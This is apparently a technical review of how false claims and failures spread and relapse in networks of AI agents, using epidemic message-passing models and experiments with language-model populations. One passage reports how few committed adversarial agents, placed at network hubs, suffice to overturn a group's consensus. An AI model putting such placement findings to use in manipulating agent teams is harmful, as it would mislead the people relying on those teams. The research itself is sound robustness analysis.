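An extra exposure can prevent a later failure. Mann and Dobson (2026), in *Space-time message passing for endemic diseases*, describe a node that stays infected for exactly two rounds and cannot be reinfected during that time. If an infection reaches it in round 1, it is infected in rounds 2 and 3. If another infection had already reached it in round 0, it is infected in rounds 1 and 2 and healthy in round 3. The exact solution for a shared tool that agents can corrupt no longer applies, because it assumed that extra failures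 only add to the damage.

### Three measures of size

One number describes the size of a finished cascade when failures are permanent, but there are at least three to consider when agents can recover. The number of agents that ever failed determines how much work someone has to recheck. The largest number failed at once matters if the team votes or acts at a particular moment. The total number of failures, including relapses, is the closest measure of the effort spent on repeated repairs.

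A chain of three agents, A–B–C, shows how far these can differ. A failed agent tries each neighbour once, succeeds with probability 0.5, and then recovers but can fail again. Only A fails at the start. Let *a* be the probability that C ever fails when A is the only failed agent, and *b* the same probability when B is the only failed agent and C has not failed yet. Then

*a* = 0.5*b*

*b* = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × *a*.

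B makes C fail directly with probability 0.5. If it doesn't, B may still have passed the error back to A, which returns the chain to its starting state. The overall probability that C fails is therefore *a* = 2/7, or 28.6%. If a failure could never return to its sender, this probability would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 1/4.

| | Permanent failure | Recovery and relapse |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all three agents ever fail | 25% | 28.6% |
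| Chance that all three are failed at once | 25% | 0% |
| Average number of agents that ever fail | 1.75 | 1.79 |
| Average of the largest number failed at once | 1.75 | 1.17 |
| Average number of failure episodes | 1.75 | 2.78 |
| Chance of more than three episodes | 0% | 25% |

The three agents are never all failed at once, because A and C can fail only in even rounds and B only in odd ones. With recovery, the team therefore looks safer to an operator who watches the number of failed agents. But recovery also makes a large total number of failures possible, which matters to an operator who pays for repairs. Ten or more failure episodes occur in 3.5% of runs.

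Recovery makes the problem harder when recovered agents can fail again. If they can't, each agent fails at most once and makes at most one attempt to mislead each neighbour, so the number that ever fail has the same distribution as under permanent failure. *Fundamentals of spreading processes in single and multilayer complex networks* (2018) likewise describes message passing for epidemics as exact on trees if recovery brings lasting immunity, but not directly applicable if nodes return to earlier states. Even without relapse, an agent's attempts to mislead different neighbours have to be independent. This condition fails if some agents take longer to notice their errors, because a slow agent has more time to mislead all its neighbours.

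SDP can still give lower and upper bounds on the tail of the number of agents that ever fail on a tree, provided that every attempt succeeds independently with probability *p* and no agent fails more than *n* times. The lower bound comes from counting only each agent's first episode of failure, which gives an ordinary cascade with transmission probability *p*. The upper bound comes from treating a channel as open if any of an agent's *n* possible attempts across it would succeed, which has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An error can travel only along open channels.

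In an example with the coordinator and two workers, each agent is a seed with probability 0.1, and *p* is 0.2. If the operator removes an agent after its third failure, the chance that all three ever fail is between 1.8% and 7.4%. This range widens quickly as *n* grows, so it is most useful for short jobs.

### Loops in time

In the chain, A can fail in round 0, pass the error to B in round 1 and get it back in round 2. Mann and Dobson draw such a history as a graph with one node for each agent in each round. Two paths lead from A in round 0 to A in round 2, one through B and one through A's memory of its state. They form a loop, even though the communication graph is a tree. This loop breaks the independence that message passing requires, just as an ordinary loop in the network would.

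The simplest remedy is to forbid the return. Shrestha, Scarpino and Moore (2015), in *A message-passing approach for recurrent-state epidemic models on networks*, define the message *f*(*j*→*i*) as the probability that *j* is currently failed because of an error that came from a neighbour other than *i*. If a failed agent infects each neighbour at rate *β* and recovers at rate *δ*, the equations are

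rate of change of *f*ᵢ = −*δf*ᵢ + *β*(1 − *f*ᵢ) Σ *f*(*j*→*i*)

rate of change of *f*(*j*→*i*) = −*δf*(*j*→*i*) + *β*(1 − *f*ⱼ) Σ *f*(*k*→*j*),

where *f*ᵢ is the probability that agent *i* is failed, and the last sum leaves out *i*. Without this rule, two neighbours would keep raising each other's estimated risk, which Shrestha and colleagues call an echo chamber. The method needs at most 2*k* messages per edge for agents with *k* possible states. The usual alternative, the pair approximation, tracks the joint state of every two neighbours and needs *k*² variables per edge.

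They compared both methods with 100,000 simulated epidemics on the friendship network of a karate club. Message passing was more accurate except at early times or when recovery was rare. Message passing is not exact, even for two agents. Suppose the first agent fails permanently at the start with probability 0.1, and the second can catch the failure only from the first. The second agent's true risk approaches 0.1 over time, but its estimated risk approaches 1. This happens because the equations treat attempts to pass on the failure at different times as independent, although they all depend on the same initial failure.

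Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2018), in *Relevance of backtracking paths in epidemic spreading on networks*, objected that epidemics often persist because infection returns to the node that sent it. In a star, the centre infects the outer nodes, recovers, and is then reinfected by them. A star with *k* outer nodes can sustain an infection for a long time once *β*/*δ* exceeds about 1/√*k*, which is about 0.1 for an orchestrator with 100 workers. The no-return equations predict that the infection dies out at any *β*, because their threshold depends on the non-backtracking matrix, whose largest eigenvalue is zero for every tree, including a star.

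The objection matters less on real networks. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras simulated epidemics on over 100 of them and found that the no-return threshold was about as accurate as one that allows returns. But forbidding returns is a poor assumption for the many agent teams that are roughly stars, because their workers report back by design. A worker that accepts a wrong claim from the orchestrator is likely to repeat it to the orchestrator.

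Mann and Dobson add returning paths back in stages, using larger and larger regions. They solve the region around each edge exactly and summarise everything outside it by messages. If an infection lasts two rounds and every node has three neighbours, the smallest region has two nodes and 9 combined states, the next has six nodes and 729 states, and the third has 14 nodes and about 4.8 million states. Their results agree closely with simulations, but no finite region contains every returning path, because an error can always travel further out before it comes back. The method gives the long-run share of infected nodes but not the distribution of cascade sizes.

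### Following whole histories

*Dynamic message-passing equations for models with unidirectional dynamics* (2014) explains that belief propagation becomes exact on trees again if its messages describe whole histories instead of single states. But each message then needs an entry for every pair of histories of two neighbours. An agent that can be working or failed in each round has 2ᵀ possible histories over *T* rounds, so a message covering 20 rounds has about a trillion entries. If failures are permanent, a message only needs to record the round in which each agent failed, if it did, and 441 entries are enough.

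*A matrix product algorithm for stochastic dynamics on networks* (2015) compresses each message into a product of small matrices, one for each round. Larger matrices make the result more accurate but slower to compute. Crotti and Braunstein built on this approach for their reweighted cascades with relapse. The approach suits short runs better than long ones. *Nonequilibrium steady-state dynamics of Markov processes on graphs* (2024) calls it inefficient for studying the state that a system settles into. Estimating a tail probability would also require each message to carry a count of failures, as in SDP.

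If each agent's next state depends only on the team's current states, a small team doesn't need these methods, because a program can list every combination of states and track their probabilities from round to round. Three states per agent (never failed, failed now, recovered) are enough to count how many agents ever failed. The result is exact even for the refund team, whose network has loops. Its five agents have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, while twenty agents would have about 3.5 billion.

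### When a count is not enough

All these methods assume that an agent responds only to how many neighbours have failed. Baumann and Starnini's experiment was designed to make this nearly true, but even there the response sometimes fell as more neighbours shared.

When an agent's response falls as more neighbours fail, its chance of failing depends on when they fail as well as how many do. Suppose an agent accepts a claim from one neighbour with probability 0.6, but with probability only 0.1 when two neighbours make it at once, because the identical wording prompts it to check. If the two neighbours fail one after the other, the agent decides twice and fails with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 64%. If they fail in the same round, it decides once and fails with probability 10%.

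Memory has a similar effect. An agent with a 30% chance of accepting a claim at each exposure has a 76% chance of failing within four exposures if it forgets each decision, but a 30% chance if it remembers its first rejection and sticks to it.

Memory can also preserve an error. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) asked small language models whether to believe forecasts, such as tomorrow's temperature in Boston, after telling them how many of ten peers believed them. They measured responses separately for agents that already held the belief and agents that did not. Then they simulated 30 agents, gradually adding and then removing permanent believers. It took many permanent believers to establish the belief, but once all the agents held it, they kept it even after the last permanent believer was removed.

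With the same number of believing neighbours, an agent can therefore believe or disbelieve a claim, depending on the past. The gap was widest for the least plausible forecasts. An operator who removes the source of an error can't assume that the team will recover by itself. A rule based only on how agents accept claims leaves out how they drop them, which injection tests rarely measure.

### A threshold for errors that agents correct

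Niu and colleagues built the most detailed model of correction in agent networks. It follows one false claim and puts each agent in one of four states, which an observer can read from the agent's messages:

- susceptible: the claim is absent and the agent holds no correction;
- exposed: the agent has received the claim but has not used or repeated it;
- infectious: the agent asserts, uses or passes on the claim as true;
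- corrected: the agent rejects the claim and still has the evidence against it.

An exposed agent either adopts the claim or rejects it. An infectious agent eventually corrects itself, and a susceptible agent may verify the facts before the claim arrives. A corrected agent can lose its evidence, for example when the text drops out of its context, and become susceptible again.

The invasion factor, *R*(err), is the average number of agents that one infectious agent infects while the claim is still rare. If all agents are alike and have *k* neighbours,

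*R*(err) = *s* × *σ*/(*σ* + *ν*) × *τ* × *k*.

Here *s* is the share of agents without a correction before the claim arrives, *σ* and *ν* are the rates of adoption and rejection, and *τ* is the average number of times an infectious agent exposes each neighbour before it corrects itself. In an irregular network, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of connections replaces *k*. In the model's averaged equations, the claim dies out if *R*(err) is below 1 and spreads if it is above 1. Correcting errors twice as fast halves *τ* and therefore *R*(err). If no agent verifies facts in advance, *s* is 1 and *R*(err) does not depend on the rate at which agents lose their corrections, although that rate determines how often they relapse.

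Fewer connections lower *R*(err), but an agent also needs connections to check its answers. Niu and colleagues represent this checking with a majority vote. If every opinion is right 65% of the time and errors are independent, an agent needs 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time. With *τ* = 0.12 and an adoption chance of 1/3, *R*(err) stays below 1 for up to 24 neighbours, so both conditions hold with 16 to 24 neighbours. With an adoption chance of 2/3, the limit is 12 and no regular network satisfies both. The weak part of this argument is the assumption that errors are independent, because language models share many of their errors. Agents that run on the same model might need far more than 16 neighbours, or might never reach 90%.

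The danger of extra connections also depends on how agents use them. If each infectious agent divides a fixed budget of *b* exposures among its neighbours, it infects the same number of others on average, however many neighbours it has. *R*(err) is therefore *b* times the adoption chance in every network in which each agent has someone to send to, so the network's density does not affect the threshold. Niu and colleagues prove this for one-way and irregular networks too.

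The simulations of 32 agents covered seven degrees from 8 to 30, three adoption chances and both kinds of communication, with 21,000 runs in total. An outbreak again means that at least seven agents became infectious at some point in the run.

| Communication | Adoption chance | Neighbours | *R*(err) | Outbreak probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed exposure per channel | 1/3 | 16 | 0.64 | 4.6% |
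| Fixed exposure per channel | 1/3 | 30 | 1.20 | 19.6% |
| Fixed exposure per channel | 2/3 | 16 | 1.28 | 26.6% |
| Fixed exposure per channel | 2/3 | 30 | 2.40 | 58.4% |
| Fixed sender budget | 2/3 | 8 to 30 | 1.20 | 15.8% to 28.2% |

The first row is well below the threshold, yet about one run in 22 still reached seven agents. In the last row, *R*(err) is the same at every degree, but the outbreak probability nearly doubles between the lowest and the highest value. With 500 runs per setting, the standard error is about two percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

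A threshold can't be used to estimate the tail because it depends only on an average. Even without a network, a branching process that starts from one agent, and in which each failure causes 1.2 others on average, reaches seven failures with probability 45% if all failures last equally long. If durations vary as they do in these simulations, the probability is 30%, because many failures end before they cause another. The simulated probabilities are lower still, probably because agents often expose neighbours that already hold the claim, and how often this happens depends on the network.

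### Six copies of one model

Niu and colleagues also tested six copies of the model grok-4.3 on 36 invented tasks, each with two possible answers. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90. Any wrong report it saw from a peer had a stated reliability of 0.80. One agent started with the wrong answer, and each of the others decided once, when a wrong report first reached it. The researchers ran all 36 tasks for one step, and ran 12 of them until the wrong answer stopped spreading.

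| Neighbours per agent | Neighbours misled by the first agent | Share of exposed neighbours misled | Share of the other five agents that ever failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (ring) | 0.67 | 33% | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% | 33% |
| 5 (everyone) | 1.67 | 33% | 33% |

More connections misled more agents at first, but going from four to five neighbours did not increase the final spread. These results follow almost entirely from the design. In all 420 decisions, the model chose the source with the higher stated reliability, or answered "unsure" when the two were equal. Therefore, only the two agents with reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.78, a third of the team, could be misled, and no cascade could exceed three agents.

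The experiment, which Niu and colleagues describe as a test of instruction-following, confirms that an agent with more neighbours exposes more of them. Each agent decides only once, so none can relapse. The experiment also can't show how likely a complete failure is.

### Populations that change their minds

Larger experiments let agents revise their answers repeatedly. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) ran 9,600 groups, usually of 32 agents, on mathematics problems and political statements. In each of eight rounds, every agent read messages from its friendly and unfriendly neighbours and answered again. In most settings, most agents never changed sides. The next largest share changed sides more than twice, so relapse was more common than a single lasting change of mind. Some of this switching may come from the schedule, because updating all agents at once can itself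 cause oscillations.

El and colleagues fitted a rule in which the probability of an agent's next answer depends on a weighted sum of its neighbours' current answers and its own initial leaning. The fitted weights are larger for friendly neighbours that are right than for those that are wrong. SDP does not include the influence of working neighbours, so it would not capture this source of recovery.

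When El and colleagues used the rule to simulate whole groups, the predicted shares of five kinds of outcome, such as a lasting majority or a reversal, were off by about three percentage points on average for mathematics and five for politics. That is impressive for such a simple rule, but it isn't accurate enough to estimate tail risk, because an error of three points is larger than a 1% chance of a very large cascade. Groups with identical agents, questions and connections also often ended differently when the experimenters ran them again, so one run is weak evidence about the next.

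*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that fixed neighbours matter. In each interaction, two agents tried to choose the same word from a pair, and each agent remembered its last five interactions. The researchers simulated up to 100,000 agents using response tables extracted from four language models. With one of the models and the words "young" and "old", populations in which any two agents could meet never agreed. When each agent had four fixed neighbours, the populations agreed in every run. When each agent still had four neighbours but the researchers reshuffled them before every interaction, the populations again failed to agree.

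The agents' responses and the number of neighbours were the same in the last two cases, so an equation that uses only these two inputs gives the same answer for both and is wrong for at least one. The equations that treat neighbours as independent describe the reshuffled population, but a real team usually keeps its connections.

Passaro and colleagues also measured how many agents that always repeat the other word are needed to overturn an established choice. In the network with the most uneven degrees, the median was 3% of the population when these agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had few neighbours. Half of the runs flip at these sizes, so a smaller group could still succeed occasionally. The researchers ran each setting 200 times, and even if none of those runs flipped, the probability of a flip could still be up to about 1.5%.
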